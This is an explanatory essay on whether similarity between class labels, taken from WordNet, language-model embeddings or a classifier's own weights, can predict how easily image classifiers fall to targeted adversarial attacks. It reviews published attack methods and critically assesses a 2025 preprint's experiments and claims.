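# Whether class similarity can predict a model's vulnerability to targeted attacks before any image is tested

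## Targeted attacks, class similarity and what an advance estimate claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would notice little or no change. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list, often the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An attack on a picture of a dog is untargeted if any wrong label will do, even another breed of dog, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "airplane".

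A targeted attack therefore involves a pair of classes, the true class of the image and the target class that the attacker wants, and some pairs are much easier to attack than others. If the easy pairs are the similar ones, a defender could use the similarity of two classes to tell how vulnerable the victim model (the model under attack) is to attacks on that pair, without running any images through it. Whether this works depends on how we define an attack and similarity, and on what we count as working.

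### How the attacks work

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every class and returns the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attack also uses the loss, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels, either to increase the loss on the true class (untargeted) or to reduce the loss on the target class (targeted).

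Targeted attacks usually have a limit, ε, on the size of the change to the image, since otherwise an attacker could paste in a photograph of an airplane. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and under the L0 norm it limits the number of altered pixels. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept ε at 16 or below in most experiments, on a pixel scale that runs to 255, because people see a change of that size as faint noise, if they notice it at all.

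Five attacks recur in the evidence.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel once, by ε, in whichever direction helps; for an image x, a target class t and a loss L, the targeted version is x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same sort, usually from a random starting point close to the image, and pulls the result back inside the budget after each step; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be.
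- MIM, the momentum iterative method of Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, also takes many steps, but each step follows a decaying running total of past gradients, which keeps the direction steady.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change δ that works, by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f falls to zero or below only once the target class has won and c is a constant that the attack tunes by binary search.
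- SPSA, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned into an attack, nudges all the pixels at random one way and then the opposite way, and estimates the gradient from the difference in the model's output.

(Some authors write FGM for FGSM. Dong and colleagues reserve FGM for the version with an L2 budget.)

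The first four need gradients, which the attacker can't compute without the victim's weights. SPSA needs only the scores that the model returns. An attacker who lacks even those can compute the change on another model and hope it also works on the victim, which is called a transfer attack. Attacks can be much less effective when transferred. When Dong and colleagues computed untargeted MIM attacks on a network called Inception v3, every image fooled that network, but the same images fooled its successor, Inception v4, only 48.8 percent of the time.

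A saturated attack, at the other extreme, is so strong that it succeeds on nearly every image whatever the target. Its success rates cannot confirm any estimate of which targets are hard, because no target is hard for such an attack.

### Scoring an attack and choosing its target

Researchers score a batch of attacks in two ways. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images whose predicted label changes to any other label. The targeted success rate is the share that receive the target label. Suppose an attacker takes 100 photographs that a model correctly labels "school bus" and aims for "fire engine". Thirty come out as fire engines, fifty as something else, and twenty are still school buses. The fooling rate is 0.80 and the targeted success rate 0.30. (The second figure can creep above the first in real data, because a model may have mistaken a few images for the target class before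 anybody attacked them.)

The target class is commonly either a wrong class drawn at random or, for each image, the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely rule because untargeted attacks on ImageNet tended to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, whereas the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) object that a random draw ignores what the labels mean, and that the least likely class can depend on an object in the background of one photograph, so the target changes from image to image for reasons that are hard to check.

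Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with no target, a random target and the least likely target. Their L2 attack succeeded every time, but the average size of the change it needed (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) rose from 0.32 with no target to 0.96 with a random target and 2.22 with the least likely one, about seven times the change needed with no target. FGSM produced some wrong label for every image, but it hit a random target on only 2 percent of them and the least likely target on none, even though Carlini and Wagner let it search for the best ε. An FGSM success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who picked the targets and how. Harder targets lead to larger changes when an attack can change the image as much as it needs to, and to more failures when the attack is crude or tightly limited in how much it can change.

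Carlini and Wagner use "best case" and "worst case" for the targets that proved easiest and hardest to reach after they had attacked every wrong class (on ImageNet, a random hundred of them). Filus and Cruz-Duarte use the same terms for the most and least similar targets, which they read off a table before attacking anything. Neither paper mentions this difference, but it is central to whether similarity can predict vulnerability. Calling the most similar class the "best case" makes it sound like the easiest to reach by definition, when that is only a hypothesis.

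### Three ways to measure similarity

Whatever supplies the similarity between two classes is a similarity source. The oldest in use is WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "entity" at the top and more specific words further down. The simplest score to take from it is path similarity: count the links on the shortest route between two words, add one, and take the reciprocal. More common in work on image classes is the measure that Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed in 1994, which also considers how specific the shared category is:

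WUP(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

Here c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, and depth counts levels from the top, with "entity" as level 1. For cat and dog in WordNet 3.0, c is "carnivore", at level 12. Cat (under "feline") and dog (under "canine") are both at level 14, so their score is 24/28, or about 0.86. Their path similarity is only 0.2, because four links separate them.

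The lowest node that cat and airplane share is "whole", at level 4. Airplane is at level 12, so their similarity score is 8/26, about 0.31. Animals and manufactured things nearly always meet at that node, so the score for such pairs depends only on each word's depth, and many pairs tie. Filus and Cruz-Duarte count these repeated values among WordNet's main drawbacks, because when several classes tie for least similar, the sorting algorithm picks the target arbitrarily. They also point out that someone has to match each label to its WordNet node by hand.

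Their alternative is to use a language model. Such a model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and texts with related meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. One feeds in the two label names, "school bus" and "fire engine", takes the resulting vectors u and v, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Filus and Cruz-Duarte did this with BERT and TinyLLAMA, which were trained on text, and with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. All three models received only the label names.

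The remaining source of similarity scores is the victim model. Its last layer holds one weight vector wₖ for each class k. The earlier layers turn an image into a feature vector h, and the logit for class k is wₖ · h + bₖ, where bₖ is a constant. The cosine formula applies to two weight vectors as it does to two embeddings, but the result is specific to that network. Two networks trained on the same photographs can have different angles between their "cat" and "dog" weight vectors, while the WordNet score for the pair is 0.86 regardless of the network.

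All of these measures are symmetric, so cat is exactly as similar to dog as dog is to cat, but the difficulty of an attack can depend on its direction. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits, trying to turn 10,000 images into each of the nine wrong digits. A 1 was easy to turn into another digit, but other digits were very hard to turn into a 1. The reverse was true of 8. This may be partly because the attack brightened pixels, which in effect adds ink, and a 1 has very little ink. A symmetric measure still gives 1-to-8 and 8-to-1 the same score. It can distinguish them only if the scores are used to rank the classes closest to each digit, since 8 may rank near the top for 1 while 1 ranks lower for 8.

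### How much information an estimate uses

Estimates of vulnerability differ in what one must have in hand to compute them. From least to most:

1. Label names only. WordNet scores and label embeddings belong here. Anybody can compute them, once, and the table is the same for every victim model.
2. Label names and the victim's weights. One can compare the classifier weights directly, or pick a target by its name and then check how far away the victim's weights put it. The static score of Filus and Cruz-Duarte, built on a rank measure called the Dissimilarity Metric, does the latter.
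3. Labelled reference images passed through the model. Papernot and colleagues devised an estimate of this sort, the adversarial distance. For a given image and target, it uses gradients to find what share of the pixels would, if brightened, raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the other classes, and subtracts that share from 1. A value near 1 suggests a hard target. Nobody has to carry an attack through to the end.
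4. An attack on each test image. This yields the targeted success rate itself, or a measure like the "hardness" that Papernot and colleagues computed for each pair of digits from the share of pixels they had to alter at different success rates.

Only the first two fit the description "before any image is tested". The fourth is what the others try to predict. The adversarial distance falls in between, and the evidence for it is encouraging but limited. Working with ten classes and one small network, Papernot and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 samples, compared the resulting grid of digit pairs with the grid of measured hardness, and judged that the two matched well enough.

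The person estimating a model's vulnerability and the attacker may have different information about it. A company testing its own classifier can use the model's weights in an estimate, even if the attacker it worries about has no access to them.

### What "reliable" could mean

Somebody who calls an advance estimate reliable might mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

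The most modest claim for an advance estimate is that it ranks similarity sources. For instance, a tester could use it to predict that the least similar targets chosen by CLIP will be harder to reach on average than those chosen by WordNet. This compares a handful of averages, each taken over many classes, so errors on individual classes can cancel out.

Ranking the targets for one true class requires much more. For a school bus, the estimate must predict whether "fire engine" is easier to reach than "teapot", and "teapot" easier than "sled dog". With a thousand classes, each true class has 999 possible targets, and an estimate could get the averages right while putting the targets in the wrong order for most classes. But a defender who fears one specific confusion needs this ranking.

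An estimate might also rank models by their vulnerability to targeted attacks. This is possible in principle if the estimate uses the victim model's weights, but not if it uses only label names, because those give every model the same score.

On the strongest reading, the estimate gives a correct success rate, for example that attacks from one class to another will succeed 30 percent of the time. An estimate computed only from the classes cannot do this, because the success rate also depends on the attack. Against the least likely target on Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner had a success rate of 100 percent with their own attack and 0 percent with FGSM. Choosing one attack as the standard does not solve the problem, because a stronger attack may reveal more vulnerability. PixelDefend, a defence, had kept a classifier at 75 percent accuracy under the attacks of its original evaluation, but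 Uesato and colleagues brought the accuracy below 10 percent with stronger attacks. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's real vulnerability, and the gap between the two depends on how good the attack was.

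## The case for estimating vulnerability from class names

Success rates also don't measure how serious the resulting mistakes are. Dogs make up 12 percent of ImageNet's classes, so a classifier under attack has many chances to mistake one breed for another. In most uses, that does far less harm than misreading a stop sign. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, objected that the fooling rate counts both mistakes equally. The case for estimating vulnerability from class names grew out of attempts to fix this, and most of the later work comes from Katarzyna Filus and co-workers at the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Informatics in Gliwice, Poland.

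### From grading mistakes to choosing targets

Mopuri and colleagues describe how different attacks made a network called GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph of a mixing bowl as "eggnog" and "viaduct", among other things. The eggnog mistake makes visual sense because photographs of eggnog always include a bowl-like container, but a viaduct looks nothing like a bowl. They also found that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary between two classes, nearly always only swapped the model's first and second choices. Across 10,000 images, it never pushed the original label below third place, a pattern that its fooling rate alone does not show.

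They proposed counting a changed label only if the new class is dissimilar enough from the old one. When measuring similarity with WordNet, they set the cut-off at a Wu-Palmer score of 0.7, so changing a cat to a dog (0.86) would not count but changing it to an airplane (0.31) would. Another version uses the cosine between the victim model's classifier weights, which Mopuri and colleagues call the model's templates for its classes.

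*NetSat* (Filus and Domańska, 2023) introduced an attack along with the Dissimilarity Metric, a way to grade the effects of attacks. The metric keeps the templates but replaces the cut-off with a rank. The institute's notes to the code (iitis, *NetSat*, 2023) describe it as a measure of "semantic damage". Ranking removes the arbitrary choice of a cut-off such as 0.7 and gives partial credit to mistakes of middling severity. It also loses some information. If many classes have nearly the same cosine with the true class, tiny differences can put them hundreds of places apart.

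Up to this point, similarity was used only after the attack, to grade the result. Filus and Domańska (2024), in *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks* (*Knowledge-Based Systems*), used it beforehand to choose the target. The accompanying code, iitis' *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (2023), builds a table of similarities between all pairs of classes and finds the most and least similar target for each. It can fill the table from WordNet's path similarity, from the Wu-Palmer measure or from a network's weights. The WordNet scores, which the institute calls "semantic similarity", are based on what the labels mean. The scores from the weights, which it calls "learned visual similarity", are based on what a particular network has learned from photographs.

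In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) argued that the mistakes a network makes when it is not under attack can be inferred from its weights, without data or experiments, provided that the classes it confuses are the ones with similar templates. Estimating vulnerability in advance extends this idea to mistakes that an attacker tries to cause.

### The Dissimilarity Metric, worked on five classes

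To compute the metric, take the victim model's templates and, for each true class, sort all the classes by cosine, nearest first. The true class comes at place 0 and the farthest class at place K − 1, where K is the number of classes. Divide the place by K − 1 to get a number from 0 to 1, and average. Filus and Cruz-Duarte describe the metric in words, and this formula fits their description:

DM = (1/N) · Σᵢ r(yᵢ, zᵢ) / (K − 1)

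Here yᵢ is the true class, r(yᵢ, zᵢ) is the rank of label zᵢ in the ordering for yᵢ, and N is the number of cases. For the static score, zᵢ is the target a similarity source picked, with one case per class. For the dynamic score, zᵢ is the label the model gives after the attack, with one case per image.

Suppose a classifier has five classes, and a language model has picked the targets from the class names alone. The numbers in brackets are the normalised ranks, which can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1 for a wrong class.

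| True class | Other classes by closeness in the victim's weights | Most similar target by name | Least similar target by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, horse, bus, airplane | dog (0.25) | airplane (1.00) |
| dog | cat, horse, bus, airplane | cat (0.25) | airplane (1.00) |
| horse | dog, cat, bus, airplane | cat (0.50) | bus (0.75) |
| bus | airplane, horse, dog, cat | airplane (0.25) | cat (1.00) |
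| airplane | bus, horse, dog, cat | bus (0.25) | dog (0.75) |

The static score, computed without testing any images, is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.30 for the most similar targets. The best possible score is 0.25, and the language model misses it only because it pairs horse with cat, while dog is closer in the victim's weights. For the least similar targets, the static score is 4.50 / 5 = 0.90, and the best possible score is 1.

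In this example, an attacker perturbs five photographs, one of each class, and aims each at its least similar class. The model classifies the cat as an airplane, which was the target, so that attack scores 1.00. It classifies the dog as a cat, the horse as a dog and the airplane as a bus, which score 0.25 each. It still classifies the bus correctly, which scores 0. The dynamic score is 1.75 / 5 = 0.35, the fooling rate is 4 / 5 = 0.80 and the targeted success rate is 1 / 5 = 0.20.

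So the dynamic score depends on the attack as well as on the targets. This attack was weak. It usually changed the label, but mostly to a similar class, so the score fell from 0.90 to 0.35. If all five images had reached their targets, the dynamic score would also have been 0.90, because it would have averaged the same five ranks.

If a similarity source agreed perfectly with the victim's weights, its static score across ImageNet's thousand classes would be about 0.001 for the most similar targets and 1 for the least similar. Random targets would average about 0.5, which is a useful baseline. A source that scored near 0.5 for both the most and least similar targets would provide no information about how the victim arranges its classes.

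As the column of orderings in the table shows, the static score needs the victim's last layer as well as the label names.

### The 2025 experiment

The fullest statement of the case is a preprint that Filus and Cruz-Duarte posted in August 2025, marked as submitted for peer review. In January 2026, its public record still showed a single version and no journal. The idea of choosing targets by similarity has appeared in a journal, in the 2024 paper, but the use of language models to choose them and the claim that vulnerability can be estimated in advance have so far appeared only in the preprint.

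The reason for bringing in language models was partly labour. When Filus and colleagues matched the labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, to WordNet, they had to correct some by hand. For "plate", for instance, WordNet's default meaning was home plate in baseball, while the photographs showed dishes. A language model needs no such matching. (It does need to cope with the same ambiguity, though, if all it gets is the word "plate", and with no manual step there is less chance that anyone notices a wrong guess. Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't discuss this.)

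Filus and Cruz-Duarte built one look-up table for each of four similarity sources: BERT, TinyLLAMA, CLIP and, as the reference, WordNet with the Wu-Palmer measure. Each table lists the most similar and least similar target for every ImageNet class, and these targets stay the same for all images and victim models. The victims were three publicly available classifiers pretrained on ImageNet: EfficientNetV2B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. The images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Filus and Domańska had used the same images and two of the three networks for NetSat.

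They then ran FGSM, PGD, MIM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SPSA against each victim with each set of targets. This gave fifteen combinations of attack and victim for each source and kind of target, or 120 runs in total. The averages over the fifteen combinations are as follows.

| Similarity source | Targeted success, most similar | Targeted success, least similar | Dynamic score, most similar | Dynamic score, least similar |
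|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 0.556 | 0.438 | 0.120 | 0.292 |
| CLIP | 0.553 | 0.392 | 0.125 | 0.312 |
| BERT | 0.477 | 0.407 | 0.188 | 0.297 |
| TinyLLAMA | 0.459 | 0.399 | 0.216 | 0.303 |

For every source of class similarity, attacks succeed more often on the most similar target classes than on the least similar ones. The gap is widest for CLIP, at 16 percentage points, followed by WordNet at 12, BERT at 7 and TinyLLAMA at 6. These gaps would be wider if the averages left out saturated attacks.

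The fooling rate varies little by comparison. For CLIP it is 0.83 with the most similar targets and 0.77 with the least similar, and for BERT it is 0.81 and 0.78. Choosing a less similar target makes the label somewhat less likely to change at all, but it mainly affects whether the model predicts the class the attacker chose.

WordNet and CLIP are best at finding the easiest targets, and BERT and TinyLLAMA do 8 to 10 points worse. For the hardest targets, all three language models do better than WordNet. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute WordNet's weakness to its tied scores among distant classes. They conclude that WordNet and CLIP judge similarity better among classes close to the true one, and that the language models judge it better among distant classes. The ties make this plausible for WordNet. It is less clear why the text-only models should do worse among close classes, and the experiment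 wasn't designed to find out. CLIP may do better there because its training on photographs makes its embedding of a label reflect what the thing looks like, which text alone conveys poorly.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte also report the spread of these averages and read the smaller spread for CLIP and WordNet on the most similar targets as a sign of stability. The standard deviations for targeted success are large, from 0.37 to 0.48, mostly because the five attacks differ in strength. Every source was tested with the same attacks and victims, so the large deviations don't show that the differences between sources are due to chance. They also don't show how a source would perform on repeated trials, which is what "stability" would normally mean.

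The dynamic scores give more detail about the misses. When an attack aims at the targets CLIP rates least similar, the predicted label lands on average 31 percent of the way down the victim's ordering, although the targets should be near the bottom. For the targets CLIP rates most similar, it lands 13 percent of the way down. The average difference between least and most similar targets is 19 percentage points for CLIP, 17 for WordNet, 11 for BERT and 9 for TinyLLAMA. Filus and Cruz-Duarte say the difference can be about a third of the whole ordering, but they base this on the maximum scores, and it is true only of CLIP (0.57 against 0.23).

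(Readers who go to the original tables should know about two slips. The formula for the targeted success rate has a "not equal" sign where it needs an "equal" sign, so that as printed it counts the misses. And the caption for the dynamic scores repeats the caption for the success rates, according to which higher is better for the most similar targets. For dynamic scores it is the other way round, as the text of the paper explains.)

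### From the static score to a claim about vulnerability

Class names can be used to estimate vulnerability only if they order the classes roughly as the victim's weights do, and if classes that are close in those weights are easier to reach with a targeted attack. The static score tests only the first condition. To support the whole approach, Filus and Cruz-Duarte argue that the static scores, which they computed for all thousand ImageNet classes, follow the same pattern as the dynamic scores, which come from real attacks. If the two are similar, they reason, one can assess the model's potential vulnerability to given targets without any images.

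The paper plots the static scores and describes the pattern in words. Among the most similar targets, TinyLLAMA's have the highest static score, meaning that the victims' weights put them farthest from the true class, and those of CLIP and WordNet have the lowest. Among the least similar targets, CLIP's have the highest. The dynamic scores follow the same pattern. For the most similar targets, TinyLLAMA has the highest score (0.216) and WordNet and CLIP have the lowest (0.120 and 0.125). For the least similar targets, CLIP has the highest (0.312).

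The averages also support the argument in a way that Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't spell out. For both kinds of target, ranking the four sources from lowest to highest dynamic score also ranks them from highest to lowest targeted success rate. Among the most similar targets, WordNet's have the lowest dynamic score and the highest success rate, followed by CLIP's, BERT's and TinyLLAMA's. Among the least similar, CLIP's have the highest dynamic score and the lowest success rate, followed by TinyLLAMA's, BERT's and WordNet's. The static score therefore tracks attack success, not only another score built from the same weights. As far as the reported pattern goes, a tester who had looked only at the static scores would have correctly ruled out TinyLLAMA as a source of easy targets and chosen CLIP for hard ones. Some of the differences in success rate are very small, however. WordNet and CLIP differ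 by 0.3 points on the most similar targets, and BERT and TinyLLAMA by 0.8 points on the least similar.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte draw conclusions of varying strength from this evidence. In the abstract, they write that static testing "offers a preliminary assessment of the effectiveness of similarity sources". In the results, they call the static score a reliable measure for evaluating and selecting these sources. They go further in their list of contributions, where they write that similarity between labels predicts how models behave under attack. In the conclusion, they write that "model vulnerability can, to some extent, be assessed in advance", which would allow security diagnostics before testing begins.

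Filus and Cruz-Duarte's claims about similarity sources rank four sources by their averages, and their evidence supports claims of that kind. A claim about model vulnerability is much broader, since it could also mean ranking the targets for one true class or ranking the three victim models, but they compare only sources. The experiment also used only the nearest and farthest classes in each ordering. A source might identify those two well and still rank the classes in between badly, and nearly all the possible targets are in between. "To some extent" is a fair hedge, but they don't quantify it, for example with a correlation between the two scores.

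### The practical gains

Filus and Cruz-Duarte also make an argument for class names that doesn't depend on prediction. They want a standard way to choose targets for security tests, and they think a table made from label names has several advantages over choosing targets at random or choosing the least likely classes.

One advantage is that the estimate takes little computation. A tester computes the table once, before any attack, and then only has to look up the target. A thousand labels require a thousand embeddings and the cosines between them. Filus and Cruz-Duarte report no timings, but this is clearly less work than running an attack such as PGD, which needs many gradient computations for every image. A tester can also repeat the process for a new dataset as soon as they have the list of class names.

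The table also makes tests repeatable. Two laboratories that use the same language model and label names will get the same targets, whichever images and victims they test. When the targets are instead the classes each victim rates least likely, a difference between attack success rates against two victims may come from the victims themselves or from their different targets. A fixed table rules out the second explanation, but it may still suit one victim's arrangement of classes better than another's, which the static score can reveal.

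The last claimed advantage is that people can make sense of the targets, because the choice depends on what the labels mean. This is convincing for the most similar targets, since anyone can see why "fire engine" might be the nearest class to "school bus". It's less convincing for the least similar ones. Hundreds of ImageNet classes have nothing to do with school buses, and if CLIP picks one of them, the only explanation is that its cosine similarity was the lowest. WordNet's choices at that distance are often arbitrary, but people can still look up the closest category that two words share.

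These gains follow from using a fixed table, so no experiment was needed to show them. An experiment would be needed to show that the table makes for better tests than the usual methods, but the results compare similarity sources only with one another, not with random or least likely targets. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks on the least likely class needed more than twice the change that attacks on random targets did, which suggests that the older rule of choosing the least likely class is already quite good at finding hard targets. CLIP's table may find harder ones, or it may find slightly easier ones that are worth having because they are the same for everybody.

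Filus and Cruz-Duarte could also have chosen targets using the victim's own weights, which the 2024 paper had used together with WordNet. They grant that this is useful for understanding a single model. They decided against it because each network arranges its classes differently, so tests on two networks would use different targets and their results would be hard to compare. That is a good reason for someone who wants to compare many models, but it doesn't apply to a company that is worried about one classifier and has its weights.

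## The case for measuring similarity inside the model

A company with one classifier and its weights can compute the cosines between the classifier weights directly instead of comparing label names. The argument for doing so is that an attacker who wants a photograph of a ski classified as "snowmobile" must push the image's features across that network's boundary between the two classes. The position of that boundary depends on the network's weights, not on how the two words relate in English. On this view, class similarity does predict vulnerability, but WordNet and language models only approximate the similarity inside the model.

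### From a cosine to a distance

Mopuri and colleagues treat classifier weights as templates because a class gets its highest score when the image's features align with that class's weight vector. The argument here starts from that observation and adds a short geometric step that they don't set out.

Call the true class g and the target class t. The network prefers g as long as w_g · h + b_g is larger than w_t · h + b_t. The two scores are equal on a flat surface in the space of features, and the distance from the image's features h to that surface is

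d = ((w_g − w_t) · h + b_g − b_t) / ‖w_g − w_t‖

The numerator is the true class's lead over the target. The denominator is how fast that lead shrinks as the features move straight towards the boundary.

Now simplify. Give every weight vector length 1, set the constants b to zero, and suppose the image is a perfect example of its class, so that its features point exactly along the class's own weight vector: h = a · w_g, where a is the strength of the response. If s is the cosine between w_g and w_t, the numerator becomes a(1 − s), the denominator becomes √(2 − 2s), and

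d = a · √((1 − s)/2)

| Cosine between the two weight vectors | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32a |
| 0 | 0.71a |
| −0.2 | 0.77a |

Going from a cosine of 0.8 to 0 more than doubles the distance, while going from 0 to −0.2 adds only about 10 percent. Most pairs of classes are in the range where the distance changes little. In GoogLeNet, Mopuri and colleagues found that 95 percent of the cosines were below 0.1 and that the lowest was about −0.25. In the simplified formula, all those pairs have distances between 0.67a and 0.79a. On average, some 950 of the 999 possible targets for a true class are in this narrow band, and anything the formula leaves out can easily reorder them. The remaining fifty or so are spread over the distances below 0.67a. So similarity in the weights should be good at picking out the few easiest targets and poor at ranking the rest. Under the Dissimilarity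 Metric, a target at rank 0.4 and another at rank 1 may be almost equally far from the true class.

An attack that reaches the boundary between g and t may still fail, because a third class can score higher than both. In the simplified case, the nearest point on the boundary is (a/2)(w_g + w_t), and a third class k scores higher there whenever its cosines with g and t sum to more than 1 + s. Suppose "husky" and "dogsled" have a cosine of 0, while "malamute" has a cosine of 0.8 with "husky" and 0.3 with "dogsled". The sum is 1.1, so an attack that takes the shortest route from husky to the boundary with dogsled produces an image classified as malamute. This is one reason failed attacks on distant targets tend to end at a class close to the true one.

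### Where attacks land when they have no target

Untargeted attacks can partly test the geometry. An attack that searches for the smallest possible change should cross the nearest boundary, so the new label should usually have a high cosine similarity to the true one.

The evidence from Mopuri and colleagues fits this for the gentlest attacks. Like DeepFool, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack mostly swapped the model's top two choices, even though they had set it up to make the original label as unlikely as possible. Some of the new labels are not especially similar to the originals in WordNet but are similar in the network's weights. For instance, DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which are both rounded and bumpy. Their Wu-Palmer score is only 0.46, in a dataset where half of all pairs score above 0.4, but their cosine in GoogLeNet's weights was 0.23, more than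 twice the 95th percentile for all pairs. Yurts and alps, which share a background of sky and open country and sometimes a shape, had a cosine of 0.137.

Mopuri and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say that such cases are not very common, because a model's top choices are usually similar in both senses. They don't report how often the new label was among the nearest classes by cosine similarity.

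Class similarity predicts the results of stronger attacks less well. FGSM and PGD led to labels with low cosine similarity to the original class far more often than DeepFool did. Even so, when Mopuri and colleagues attacked 800 photographs of dogs from 117 breeds, the attacks tailored to each image often changed the predicted label to another breed.

The clearest exception is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Under one such attack, GoogLeNet assigned all 50,000 validation images to 17 percent of the classes. Mopuri and colleagues call these sink classes and repeat a hypothesis that they take up an unusually large share of the feature space. If an attack causes images of coral, buses and terriers to receive the same few labels, the outcome depends mainly on the target class, and a similarity score for a pair of classes cannot represent that.

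Untargeted attacks can test only part of the claim. They show which class is easiest to reach from each image, but not whether the two-hundredth nearest class is easier to reach than the eight-hundredth.

### How well WordNet agrees with the weights

The Gliwice group published several comparisons in 2025 that help show how much a tester loses by using class names instead of model weights. In the largest, *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, Filus and Domańska computed the cosine between every pair of classes in each of 42 networks trained on ImageNet, then compared the results with WordNet's path similarity. The networks included convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another.

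The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match and around 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.08 for the network MobileViT-small to 0.375 for VGG19. Filus and Domańska also report the cosine between the two whole tables of similarities, which is much higher, at 0.82 to 0.86. But MobileViT-small scores 0.82 on that measure with almost no agreement in rank, so a high cosine is little evidence that WordNet puts the classes in the right order.

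The list of 42 includes the three victims from the experiment by Filus and Cruz-Duarte, with rank correlations of 0.11 for MobileNetV2, 0.19 for EfficientNetV2B0 and 0.20 for ResNet50V2. These correlations are low, yet on the same networks, targets chosen using WordNet were easier than those chosen using any other similarity source. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack experiment used the Wu-Palmer measure instead of path similarity. The correlations are probably low because they cover all 499,500 pairs of classes, nearly all of them far apart. Among distant pairs, WordNet has many ties and the cosines differ little, so two rankings can match on each class's closest neighbours and still have a low correlation overall.

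Filus and Domańska's lists of neighbours suggest that this is half right. Here are the three classes nearest to each of four examples, according to WordNet and the ResNet101 network.

| Class | Nearest in WordNet | Nearest in ResNet101's weights |
|---|---|---|
| tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
| alp | volcano, promontory, cliff | valley, ski, mountain bike |
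| sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |
| ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |

WordNet and the vision model agree well about sharks. For manufactured things, though, WordNet's neighbours are often useless for guessing which classes the model treats as similar. We wouldn't expect an attacker to make a model mistake a ski for a cigarette lighter more easily than for a snowmobile. Filus and Domańska attribute many of the network's choices to things that people photograph together, such as divers with sharks or tents with sleeping bags. A photograph of skis on a slope already contains the snow that usually surrounds a snowmobile, so an attacker would plausibly have less to add.

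The weights also reflect mistakes in the training data. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but whoever filled the ImageNet folder used pictures of sunglasses, which have a class of their own. A transformer called Swin-Base has this pair among its twenty closest. For an attacker, the two classes are practically one, and a source that goes by definitions will miss this. (A language model might well get it right for the wrong reason, since the names are nearly identical.)

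Filus and colleagues compared only the strongest links between classes. In eight networks trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, they joined the classes into a tree by their highest cosines, found the most specific WordNet category that each linked pair shared, and averaged the depth of those categories. The networks averaged between 7.1 and 7.6, against about 8.5 for trees built from WordNet's own scores. Filus and colleagues regard depths of 7 to 8 as highly specific, which seems generous, since level 7 is "animal" for a golden retriever and "container" for a garbage truck. Still, the networks' averages are fairly close to WordNet's, which supports the idea that similarity in the networks matches WordNet best for near neighbours.

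Filus and colleagues then checked these links against the networks' mistakes on ordinary images. In networks with deeper trees, the weights accounted for a larger share of the common confusions. So the reliability of the weights depends on the network, even for mistakes made without an attacker.

### What the weights leave out

No photograph is a perfect example of its class. A more realistic description of its features is h = a · w_g + u, where u stands for whatever is particular to that image. With the other simplifications in place, the distance becomes

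d = a · √((1 − s)/2) + (w_g − w_t) · u / ‖w_g − w_t‖

Suppose a diver in the background of a shark photograph makes the last term −0.3a for the target "scuba diver". If the two classes have a cosine of 0, the distance falls from 0.71a to 0.41a, the same distance a perfect example would have if the cosine were about 0.67. A number computed for a pair of classes can't include u, because u changes from one photograph to the next.

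The weight vectors also differ in length, and the constants b are not zero. Anyone with access to the last layer can read both, but cosine similarity leaves them out. They are one reason an attack from g to t can be harder than one from t to g.

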